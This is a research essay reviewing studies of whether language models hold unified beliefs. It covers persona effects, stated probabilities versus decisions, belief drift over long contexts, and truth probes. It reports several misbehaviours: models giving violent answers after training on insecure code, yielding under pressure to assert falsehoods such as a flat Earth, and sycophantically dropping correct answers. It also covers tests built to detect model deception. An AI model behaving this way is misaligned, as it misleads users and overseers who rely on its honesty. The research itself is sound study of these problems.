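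In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) branched conversations to measure how much beliefs vary between instances of one model. They used 30 cases in each of three domains. The model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a survey experiment had produced the higher average. For each case, the model wrote five separate passages of reasoning, with no instruction to commit to a number. After each passage, the researchers asked for a probability and drew five separate answers. This gave 750 answers per domain from each of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

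The variation among answers about one case has two parts. Let V₁ be the variance due to differences between the passages, and V₂ the variance among answers that follow the same passage. The share that the passage explains is

V₁ / (V₁ + V₂).

This measure would be 1 if answers depended only on the passage they followed, and 0 if the choice of passage made no difference. It was typically about 0.5, so instances that shared a passage of reasoning tended to share a credence, which differed from that of instances that had reasoned through the same case separately.

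The figure covers only disagreement about the same case. It leaves out differences between cases, such as a patient with several risk factors and one with none, so it doesn't show that half of what a model believes belongs to the instance. It also doesn't show that each instance has an exact credence, because the other half of the variation arose after the shared passage.

In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder drew 20 passages per case and followed each with 16 questions, three asking for a probability or likelihood and 13 asking for a decision. They inferred a degree of belief from one group of answers and used it to predict the other group. The predictions were usually better, sometimes by a wide margin, when both groups followed the same passage. But they were generally still better than chance when the groups followed different passages about the same case. Smolin and Wilder take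 this to suggest that instances with the same weights tend to have similar beliefs, and that it will sometimes be useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from the model's.

Whether the differences between passages violate unity depends on what counts as evidence. Reasoning gives the model no new facts about a patient, so an ideal believer with the same information would reach the same credence each time. A limited reasoner may notice in one passage that the patient's age matters and overlook it in another. If noticing this counts as gaining evidence, a single b might still describe both instances. This explanation doesn't apply to the citing assistant, because a question about tax contains no overlooked argument about what the software displays. The branching experiment also used two models well behind the best of 2026. Its cases were uncertain, so reasoning could more easily reach different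 conclusions, and beliefs about plain facts may vary less.

### The character

Researchers at Anthropic (2026) liken a pre-trained model to an author who has to understand the psychology of the characters in a story. On their account, later training makes the helpful assistant the usual character. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" only for a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that is recognisable when it recurs. They argue that personas have identifiable causes inside the model.

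Part of their evidence comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it began to give violent and anti-human answers to questions unrelated to programming. Later studies traced such changes to directions in the activations that correspond to character traits. Adding activation along one of these directions makes a model behave badly across many subjects, and subtracting it suppresses the behaviour. The training probably activated a character that was already available to the model, since insecure code could hardly have taught it new opinions about politics and dinner guests.

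Beckmann and Butlin use the term "model-persona view" for the view that all conversations in which a persona is active belong to one mind. Chalmers has had emails from people who believe they have brought out a conscious being in a chatbot over many conversations, and he calls this kind of character Aura. If a user loses their account, starts again with the same model and coaxes Aura back, it seems natural to say they have found the same Aura, not made a new one. The view also answers the complaint that a model's behaviour is incoherent, since each persona may be coherent even if the model as a whole is not.

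The main objection is that Aura in one conversation has no memory of Aura in another, so only a similar character and a shared mechanism unite them. One user might also credibly tell Aura about an event after its training ended, while another credibly tells it something incompatible. A single mind would then believe p and not-p at the same time. Beckmann and Butlin reply that such a mind would have many independent branches, and that contradictory beliefs on different branches are no stranger than a person holding different beliefs at different times, since different experiences explain the difference in both cases.

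Under the definition b_c(p) = b(p | e_c), this contradiction is consistent with unified beliefs, because the two branches have different evidence and a single b can give both credences. This explanation does not cover the citing assistant, because the researcher's question and the tax question differ only in framing. If the same persona answers both, its beliefs are not unified.

On this view, an edit would revise the beliefs of one persona and might leave the others alone. To test such an edit, researchers would have to make sure that the same persona was active in every test and that the training had not made a different persona the usual one, as training on insecure code did. Both checks assume that personas have boundaries. One study that Beckmann and Butlin discuss had models play 275 roles and looked for the main dimensions along which their activations varied. Four dimensions captured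 70% of the variation in Gemma 2 27B, but 19 were needed in Llama 3.3 70B. Having few dimensions makes personas easier to map but doesn't show where one ends and the next begins. If personas blend into one another, there may be no fact about whether two conversations involve the same believer. And if training ever left the assistant as the only available persona, this view would give the same answer as the one that identifies the believer with the weights.

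The fourth candidate, a persona within one instance, suits conversations in which the character changes. A long discussion of the model's own experience can shift it from the assistant to a persona called Aura, whose values conflict with the assistant's. Treating the two as separate believers keeps each one coherent. But Aura inherits the assistant's stored activations, including its beliefs and plans, and so starts with the assistant's memories. Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his skull, also kept his memories, and people usually regard him as one man who changed.

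Beckmann and Butlin tested how a persona lasts through a conversation by filling the context of Qwen 3 32B with an Aura conversation. They then shifted the stored activations for the model's own past replies about 15% towards the assistant, without changing the text. When asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered model always called itself a language model. The persona therefore depended partly on stored activations, not just the text. The experiment was small and used one model, but it supports the idea that something more than a transcript connects a character's replies.

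If this fourth candidate holds the beliefs, an edit sets what each persona believes when it first appears in a conversation. If a researcher prompts the model to play a different character and then finds the old belief, that does not show that the edit failed for the assistant.

### Telling a changed belief from a role

A model can also play a part without taking on the character's beliefs. Researchers who build tests for lie detectors often establish what a model believes in one context and count it as lying if it contradicts that belief in another. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn that the second context may have changed the belief. They told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba. They meant this to produce a simple lie about its identity, but concluded that Gemini had probably come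 to believe it was Qwen.

Their main test was to say "You can stop roleplaying now" and ask the model to tell them about itself. They compared the Qwen prompts with scenarios from MASK, a set of prompts that put models under pressure to lie. In one, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini replied with stage directions describing how it snapped to attention, which suggests it took the scene for fiction. The request to stop almost always brought back the Gemini identity after MASK scenarios, but it was very hard to get Gemini to give up the Qwen identity after a prompt had plainly stated that it was Qwen.

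Gemini might simply have been obeying its system prompt. To test this, Smith and colleagues changed the wording to "Pretend you are" or "Act like you are" Qwen, and the request to stop then worked. It also worked when the prompt assigned an obviously fictional character or an implausible one, such as a political figure. They asked four models how likely they were to receive each prompt in real use, and all four rated the Qwen prompts far more plausible than the MASK scenarios. Gemini may have read "you" in that question as any AI assistant, but when the question specified the model itself, every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash still rated the Qwen prompts plausible in most cases.

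These controls make simple obedience less likely but do not rule it out. "You can stop roleplaying now" cancels an instruction to pretend. The system prompt "You are Qwen" contains no such instruction, so a model that was only following its prompt literally might also keep calling itself Qwen. The fictional characters are also a limited control, because a model might recognise those prompts as invitations to role-play and treat the Qwen prompt as an order about what to call itself.

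Parts of the evidence are anecdotal, and the effect may be specific to Gemini. Long questioning with convincing evidence could restore the original identity, as one would expect of a belief, but so could contrived prompts like those used to get around a model's safety training. The effect also ran in only one direction, since users could not easily persuade Gemini that it was Qwen when there was no system prompt.

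If the belief did change, it changed without any edit to the weights and without affecting other conversations with Gemini. That fits either a believer confined to one conversation or a single believer in the weights that takes a system prompt as evidence about how a company has set it up, since b(p | e_c) may then be high in one conversation and low in another. Smith and colleagues expect the same difficulty with beliefs that researchers implant by training on synthetic documents. They think how much such a belief depends on context probably has more to do with its content than with how the model acquired it.

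## Whether one underlying belief predicts a model's answers and choices

Researchers can look for a unified belief without editing the model by asking it many differently worded questions about one matter and checking whether a single degree of belief accounts for all its answers. The strongest evidence for unity comes from such a study by Smolin and Wilder, whose branching experiment compared instances of the same model.

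They used the same three domains and 16 questions as in that experiment, with 500 cases per domain. For a patient who might have kidney disease, the three likelihood questions asked for a number, a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one of five ranges. Of the 13 decision questions, one simply asked whether to screen the patient. Four told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%. Four offered a bet, and four stated how much worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

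These versions had equivalent payoffs. A bet that wins 9 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking when the probability of illness is above 10%. Screening is worthwhile above the same threshold if a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless test. Calling the decision a bet adds no information about the patient's kidneys, so the versions differ only in framing, and a model with a unified belief state should treat them alike.

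### One number per case

Smolin and Wilder suppose that each case has one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill. Let a_j = 1 mean that the model screens the patient or takes the bet in decision *j*. The probability that it does so follows the formula

logit Pr(a_j = 1) = α_j + β_j × logit(z),

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) and β_j must be positive. The size of β_j determines how sharply the choice responds to belief. Together with α_j it also determines a tipping point, the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to choose either option. With α_j = 6.6 and β_j = 3, the tipping point is 0.1. The model would then screen a patient with *z* = 0.05 about 10% of the time and a patient with *z* = 0.2 about 92% of the time. When the question asks for a probability, the formula spreads the answers around *z* itself, which ties the hidden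 number to an ordinary scale of probability.

β_j must be positive because otherwise a single number, *z*, could fit any set of answers. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions can turn out in 8,192 ways, so each combination could be given its own value of *z*. When β_j is positive, a rise in *z* must make each of the 13 choices more likely, which rules out some combinations. Suppose a model screens Maria but declines a bet that she is ill, and does the opposite with Tom. The screening decisions require Maria's *z* to be higher than Tom's, and the bets require it to be lower, so no pair of values makes all four choices likely.

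*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) justifies this condition by proving that a version of it holds for all agents in a broad class of roughly rational ones, whatever their goals and even if their choices are partly random. In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder adds that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. He considers talk of belief useful when the predictions come from treating the system as at least somewhat rational.

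Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula separately for each model and domain, then tested it on cases they had held back. They estimated *z* for each case from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. Their main score, concordance, is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. Across nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, scores broadly rose with general capability. Capable models scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower.

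Smolin and Wilder found that adding a second hidden number barely changed the predictions. It should have improved them if a model had one credence guiding what it says and another guiding what it does, and the two varied separately from case to case. Letting each answer depend on *z* through a more flexible rising curve didn't help either.

They also tested whether the formula worked for kinds of question it had not been fitted to. They fitted it to two of the three framings (thresholds, costs and bets) and predicted decisions in the third, then did the same with domains. The predictions stayed highly accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. A single stated probability also predicted a model's other answers well. In the best models, it had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined.

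A model can have high concordance and still show a gap like the citing assistant's, because concordance depends on the order of the cases and α_j can differ between questions. If a model became more confident of illness by the same amount on the logit scale whenever it faced a bet, the patients would stay in the same order, and the change in belief would appear in the formula as a lower tipping point for bets.

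Comparing the fitted tipping points with the ones the prompts called for helps rule this out. In weaker models, the tipping points depended on the framing, and the models often needed a higher *z* to act when the action was a bet. That might reflect caution about gambling rather than a different belief. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested, the tipping points were closest to the instructed ones and the framing effects largely disappeared. If the model's credence had shifted between framings, its tipping points would have shifted too, unless something else cancelled out the change.

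### Beliefs formed from the prompt

Each of the 16 prompts contained the facts of the case, such as the patient's age and blood pressure history or the transcript of the game, so the model could work out its belief from scratch each time. Two doctors who read the same notes may agree about a patient because they were trained in the same way, without sharing any state of mind. Smolin and Wilder's results show that capable models draw a stable conclusion from facts in the prompt. But if the edited fact is that the software removes citations, a user's question about tax doesn't mention it, and the model has to apply it without a reminder. Their experiment doesn't test whether it would.

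The questions also resemble one another more than the citing assistant's two contexts do. Each one directs the model's attention to the unknown and requires a single judgement. The equivalent for the assistant would be 16 questions, some of them bets, about whether users can see citations. Its answers might all reflect a credence of 0.02, and it might still cite sources in its tax advice. Smolin and Wilder leave tasks beyond single decisions to future work, and their prompts do not vary the model's persona.

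### Stated confidence and decisions

If a model's stated probability expresses the belief behind its decision, it should reflect all the information the model uses to decide. Suppose a model gives a probability of 30% for every patient in a group, but diagnoses the disease more often in those who turn out to have it. Its decisions then depend on information missing from its stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues looked for such information in four diagnosis tasks, asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations.

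Yamin and colleagues found that the decision added some information to the stated probability in all 16 combinations of model and task, though mostly a small amount for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. The patient's details were the same in both conversations, so new evidence cannot explain the difference, though some of it may come from models rounding their probabilities. Yamin and colleagues also varied the framing by telling the models that a squared-error rule would score their probabilities. This changed the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as asking the original question again did, but it changed Llama's considerably more.

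Stated probabilities can also conflict with one another. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures this by the sure profit a bookmaker could make from a model's forecasts, as the bookmaker did from Ann. GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 questions for each of 100 stock-days. The sure profit averaged about 0.2% of the money staked and reached 1% on six stock-days. Rounding could account for at most 0.005%, so the incoherence was real, but the profit was far smaller than the 88 cents on the dollar that a bookmaker could make from credences of 0.9 and 0.02.

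Older models showed much larger gaps between their stated beliefs and their bets. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models how likely events were, using 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. They then showed the models a market probability for each event and asked them to bet. A model that thinks an event is 35% likely should bet against it if the market probability is 45%. No model's bets matched its stated beliefs more than 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT-4o models bet against their stated beliefs more often than not. Six of the seven models consistently chose the right side when betting on a fair coin, so most understood the task.

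The models saw the market probability, which is evidence, only when they bet. But trusting the market would not by itself make a model change sides. A model that moves from 35% towards 45% still ends up below the market, so it should make a smaller bet on the same side. Other differences between the prompts may matter more. When betting, the models were told to form their own estimate and could reason first, while one of the two ways of measuring belief allowed only the letter T or F. Pal and colleagues' example betting prompt also illustrates the rule with a bet on "yes" and none on "no". If these differences changed the models' estimates, the changes came from framing or fresh reasoning, not from new facts about the event.

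Pal and colleagues used 767 patient records to test how models respond to evidence. They showed a model some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They used Bayes' theorem to calculate what the second credence should have been, given the model's first credence and its own estimates of how likely the extra measurements were with and without diabetes. The typical gap between the model's second credence and the calculated one was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

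A single function b(p | e_c) would not produce such gaps if the models' estimates were their real beliefs. However, the probability of a particular combination of age, weight and blood pressure is hard to estimate, so the errors may lie in those estimates rather than in the updating. Another result doesn't depend on those estimates. In every model except GPT-4o, the second credence predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, even though the model had more information. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, which probably hurts performance more on this task than on a simple factual question.

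Current models seem better at acting on their stated beliefs. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to following the odds in Smolin and Wilder's bets, and GPT-5's decisions gave little information beyond its stated probabilities. It is unclear how much of this improvement would carry over to the Metaculus test, because neither study repeated it and an invented bet with simple odds is easier than one against a market.

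### Changes over a long context

A long conversation can change a model's answers by giving it reasons to change its mind, but also in other ways. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions before and after a task. In one task, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or of whether to answer a possibly unsafe request. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. In another task, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. Grok 4 then changed its answers to 27.2% of survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%.

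One study measured behaviour with tasks in which each option implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant does. Debate changed GPT-5's choices in 40.6% of cases, less often than it changed the model's stated positions. It changed Claude's choices in 40.0% of cases, more often than it changed Claude's stated positions. When one model tried to persuade another, stated positions tended to change in the early rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation went on. These differences don't prove that separate beliefs guided answers and choices. If it takes a larger change in belief to alter a choice than an answer, a single belief that changes steadily will alter the answer first.

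The debates are weak evidence against a unified belief state, because a model that had one could reasonably change its answer in response to a good argument. Many of the questions were also about what people ought to do, and it is unclear what would count as evidence for an answer. When a model changes its answer to such a question, its preferences may have changed rather than its beliefs.

Geng and colleagues used the reading task to try to separate the effect of specific information from the general influence of the text. They replaced up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic with a note that the content had been removed. Grok 4 still changed between 83% and 90% of its answers on a selected set of topics after reading conservative texts, and the removals had no consistent effect. The researchers concluded that the broader framing of the texts caused most of the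 change. The test does not establish this, since a passage about distrust of central government can be an argument against gun control without mentioning guns. They acknowledge that similarity of meaning is an imperfect measure of relevance.

*From Drift to Coherence* (ICML 2026) describes a cleaner test, in which the model reads no arguments. It answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers left in the context. It gets no new information about the subject, so its probabilities should stay the same on average, but they drift at first and then settle. The model may be treating its own guesses as new evidence. A model with a unified belief state would not do this, because the guesses came from what it already believed. Further training with a penalty for this inconsistency substantially reduced the drift without making the answers less accurate.

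Geng and colleagues' results come from models of 2025, and their percentages may not apply to current ones.

### Core beliefs under pressure

People hold some beliefs so firmly that they keep them even when they can't answer an argument against them. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether models keep affirming five such propositions under pressure: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings were real, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. A user denied one of these and then pressed the model for up to 20 turns without offering evidence about it. Some messages appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that the model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing, or cited its earlier concessions as arguments against it.

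They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. All 16 gave way, meaning they either endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement. Appeals to friendship and trust were enough for the October models, which typically gave way within three to eight turns. Some of the newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected those appeals and pointed out the user's contradictions. They gave way only after longer arguments about whether they could know anything, or after the user described and criticised how these models argued.

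These were framing differences if the test is whether they gave evidence about the proposition. An appeal to friendship has no bearing on the shape of the Earth. The sceptical argument is harder to classify, because an agent that learned its training data were unreliable would have a reason to be less confident in everything it had learned from them. That could justify suspending judgement, but not asserting that the Earth is flat. Sokol and colleagues count both responses as giving way and don't report how often each occurred. They also count a model as giving way if it did so in any of five runs, so their results show that a model could give way but not how often it did.

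A model may also say that the Earth is flat without believing it. One prompt demanded that the model state the false claim without caveats. Sokol and colleagues told models not to answer hypothetically and excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that a model could still have been pretending or accommodating the user. GPT-4o went on to describe ships receding across a flat sea, which fits either a changed belief or a story. A task that depended on the Earth's shape, such as planning a long flight, would help to distinguish the two, especially if the request didn't mention the argument. The results show that pressure can change what models say, but without such a test they don't establish whether any belief that guides other behaviour has changed.

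Pal and colleagues tested whether models defend confident answers more than doubtful ones. They challenged models' answers to questions about science, general facts, arithmetic and computer code, then compared how often each model kept its answer with how confident it had been. A score of 1 on this comparison means that more confidence always went with more resistance, and −1 means the reverse. GPT-4o scored 0.84 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. A model with a single credence could change some of its answers even though the challenge supplied little evidence, because a user's disagreement is a reason to doubt an uncertain answer.

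### Beliefs among other beliefs

Confidence in a proposition on its own may not predict whether it will survive in other company. A model might be equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, yet also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as a live possibility. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, define the stability of a belief P by pairing it with every other proposition x that the model does not reject:

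γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P given x) > t) / (number of x),

where *t* is the threshold for counting as a belief. If P stays above the threshold with 80 of 100 other propositions, its stability is 0.8.

They estimated these probabilities by applying truth probes to sentences of the form "Given x, P" in 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. By itself, confidence in a belief explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Neither a model's size nor its number of layers was consistently related to stability across the three subjects.

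Most pairs of facts about cities are unrelated. Learning that Surat is in India should leave a unified believer just as sure that Oslo is in Norway, so a loss of belief after such a statement would be a framing effect. But the measure also gives a belief P a lower score when the probe doubts the preceding statement x. If the probe gives x a 40% chance of being false, the rules of probability that Dies and colleagues adopt allow "Given x, P" at most a 60% chance of being true, even when P is certain. An estimator that adjusts for this puts most stability scores near 1. The two estimators rank beliefs broadly similarly, so the rankings are more informative than the scores.

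Dies and colleagues tested whether the rankings predicted behaviour by matching beliefs that a model held with similar confidence but different stability. They then challenged each belief three times in conversation and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. On average, it changed more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. However, the effects were small and uncertain. Only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals were entirely above zero, and one was entirely below it. The 12 models came out in 2024 and early 2025, so the study cannot show whether the strongest current models are more stable.

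### Correct reports and wrong moves

Even a unified belief may fail to guide action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed the small open model gpt-oss-20b in a grid world with a key and a locked door. The model could see the whole grid at every step. In three cases they examined, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to walk into the wall. The grid was the same for the report and the move, so a change in evidence does not explain the mismatch.

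One study measured the gap between a model's beliefs and its actions across 3,194 moves. It used classifiers similar to truth probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and used the model's moves to estimate how much the model valued each position. The belief–action gap is the value of the best move, given these beliefs, minus the value of the move the model made. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning seemed to bring the model's actions closer to its beliefs, although the classifiers became less accurate about its location.

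These figures depend on estimating the model's values correctly, because a wrong estimate will make the model appear to act against its beliefs. The estimated values predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for picking one of the four directions at random. The larger gap before reasoning may therefore partly reflect poor estimates of the model's values.

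Asking the model directly avoids this problem. Okcu and colleagues stopped its reasoning at many points, asked which move it preferred and separately asked six questions about the current state of the grid. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. The model could have had unified beliefs about the grid but an unreliable way of choosing moves. The experiment used one small model, so it is a poor guide to how often stronger agents behave this way.

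The model's written reasoning had a large effect on its choice. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence into that reasoning saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model always switched to the suggested move when it had given less than a 70% probability to the move it would otherwise have made, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases. An edited model could therefore answer questions about a new claim correctly and still act as before, if the claim never comes up in the reasoning that leads to the action.

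## Whether activations contain one representation of truth

A model could have a single belief and still behave inconsistently. The citing assistant might represent "the software shows citations" as false in every conversation but not use that representation when it drafts tax advice, much as the grid-world model reported a wall correctly and then moved into it. Researchers use truth probes to look for such a representation.

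### How a probe works

Researchers start with statements that they can label as true or false. They run each one through the model and usually save one layer's activations at the last token, which can draw on the whole sentence. After subtracting the average, they have a list of numbers h for each statement. They then look for a list of weights w that makes

p = σ(w · h)

close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Here w · h means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The list w is the truth direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, it has 4,096 numbers, and researchers can fit a different one at each of the 32 layers.

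Suppose each activation were a list of only two numbers. "Paris is in France" gives (0.5, 1.5), and "Paris is in Japan" gives (−0.5, −1.5). The simplest probes subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, which here gives the direction (1, 3). The probe is then tested on a city that wasn't in the training data. "Oslo is in Norway" gives (0.4, 1.2), so the total is 1 × 0.4 + 3 × 1.2 = 4, and p is 0.98. But "Oslo is not in Peru", which is also true, gives (0.4, −1.2), so the total is −3.2, and p is 0.04.

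The first number in this example is positive for every true statement. The second is positive for true statements without "not" and negative for true statements with it. The training sentences contained no negations, so the two numbers rose and fell together, and the probe relied mainly on the larger one.

Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions require a direction to work across topics and phrasings and to affect what the model does. Evidence of a single belief also requires the reading for a given claim to stay the same when the framing changes, because a direction may work in two framings and still mark the same claim as true in one and false in the other.

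### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method that needs no labels. It takes pairs of sentences that contradict each other, such as "the earth is flat" and "the earth is not flat". If the probe gives them the values p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term pushes the two values to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a post by two philosophers who examined the method, reports that the probes were often over 80% accurate and did slightly better than the models' own answers. That suggested models sometimes represent a statement as true while saying it is false.

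In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reimplemented Burns and colleagues' method for Meta's LLaMA 30b, using simple sentences and their negations. Their probes met the training goal almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate, and guessing would score 50%. A probe can meet the goal without tracking truth. For example, if it gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it, both terms of the training loss are zero, but it is right only about half the time. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations in a way that should block this solution, but accuracy stayed low when Levinstein and Herrmann made the same adjustment.

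Probes trained on labelled statements also did badly on negated scientific facts. Their accuracy was 40.8% at the model's last layer and 37.3% at an earlier one. Adding the same facts without the negation, and a set of negated statements about companies, to the training data raised these figures only to 52.6% and 60.1%. Levinstein and Herrmann suspected that the probes had picked up something other than truth, such as whether people commonly believe a statement or whether textbooks contain it.

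They also warn against reading a probe's output as the model's credence. In Burns and colleagues' method, outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 incur a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 incur only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 or 1, however uncertain the model is. A reading of 0.99 for the citing assistant would not mean that b_c(p) was 0.99.

### One direction or several

Later work found more evidence for a general representation of truth. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark used carefully built sets of simple statements and found directions that carried over between topics and sentence structures. In *Truth is universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained why negation had caused problems. They found one direction that marks truth in general and another that reverses when a sentence contains "not", like the two numbers in the Oslo example.

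The balance between the two changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each probe by how often it rated a true statement above a false one, so a perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that gets every pair backwards scores 0. Probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" scored almost 1 on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences they scored about 0 between layers 4 and 10, then did well from the middle layers on. In the example, this improvement would correspond to the training activations becoming (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). The direction would then be (3, 1), and "Oslo is not in Peru", now at (1.2, −0.4), would get 0.96. Levinstein and Herrmann tested late layers of a different model, so this doesn't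 fully explain their result.

Probes still failed to generalize to harder statements. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but in a different form.

Asking whether a statement is correct also changed the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues found that, for simple facts, the direction for a bare statement was almost at right angles to the direction for the same statement after the words "Is the following correct?" In the case of the citing assistant, a researcher's question about the software may trigger one encoding of truth, while a request for tax advice triggers another. A probe trained on the first could then give wrong results on the second, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that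 the model's belief had changed.

However, right angles between directions are weaker evidence than they seem. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that the ordinary measure of the angle between two directions explained only 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets. Most of the thousands of numbers in an activation hardly vary, and they add noise to the comparison. A measure that gives them less weight explained 98%. Poulis and colleagues also tested transfer, which dropped sharply at some layers, so the question did have an effect there.

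Ying and colleagues argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. These probes scored only about 0.55 on what they call sycophantic lying. To produce it, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user claimed expertise and gave an answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model dropped its first answer for the user's.

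But a mathematician's opinion is evidence about mathematics. If the model trusted the user, it came to believe the new answer, and a good probe should have classified that answer as true. A probe trained on all the datasets together could distinguish changed answers from unchanged ones. This shows that the activations contain information about whether an answer changed, but not that the model disbelieved what it said.

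A direction that separates true statements from false ones well may also have little effect on a model's answers. Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of a smaller Llama model while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the effect on the odds of a right answer against a wrong one. Shifts along specialised directions improved the odds by about 5% on average, and shifts along the general direction worsened them by about 7%. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specialised ones that a probe can detect but the model doesn't use. Mendozza and Søgaard found more reliable effects on behaviour. Their results were most encouraging for single attention heads, so some of the difference may come from where researchers intervene.

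### What the surrounding text does to a truth direction

A single belief should change when the context contains evidence, so a probe reading that depends on context doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a unified belief state. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) separated responses to evidence from other changes. They put other sentences before statements from school science questions and picture captions. For "In New York, days are shortest in December", a relevant premise is that December falls in New York's winter. They also used unrelated sentences and strings of random letters, neither of which should affect the probe reading.

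They measured each error as a fraction of the relevant premise's effect. Suppose a probe gives a statement 0.5 by itself, 0.8 after the relevant premise and 0.65 after an unrelated one. The error is then 0.15/0.3, or one half. In versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with 7 or 13 billion parameters, the probes generally responded to relevant premises, but irrelevant text often changed their outputs too. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) likewise reports that relevant context usually changes truth directions more than random context does. A single b(p | e_c) is consistent with the response to relevant context but not with the response to irrelevant context.

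Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations for a premise along the truth direction. The reading for the next statement tended to shift too, which suggests that the model uses the direction to draw inferences from the text. It remains unclear whether that reading shows how likely the statement is if the premise is true, or the model's overall belief in the statement, which also takes into account its doubts about the premise.

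A model could develop a direction that tracks what the text treats as true without having anything like belief. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements appeared alongside other true statements, and false statements alongside other false ones. The model developed a truth direction because distinguishing the two kinds of text helped it predict the next words.

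In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B, using science questions with nothing else in the context. After a user announced "opposite day" and the conversation gave a couple of reversed answers, the probe marked false answers as true, because it had been tracking which answer was appropriate. Adding opposite-day examples to the training data produced a probe that gave correct readings with or without the game.

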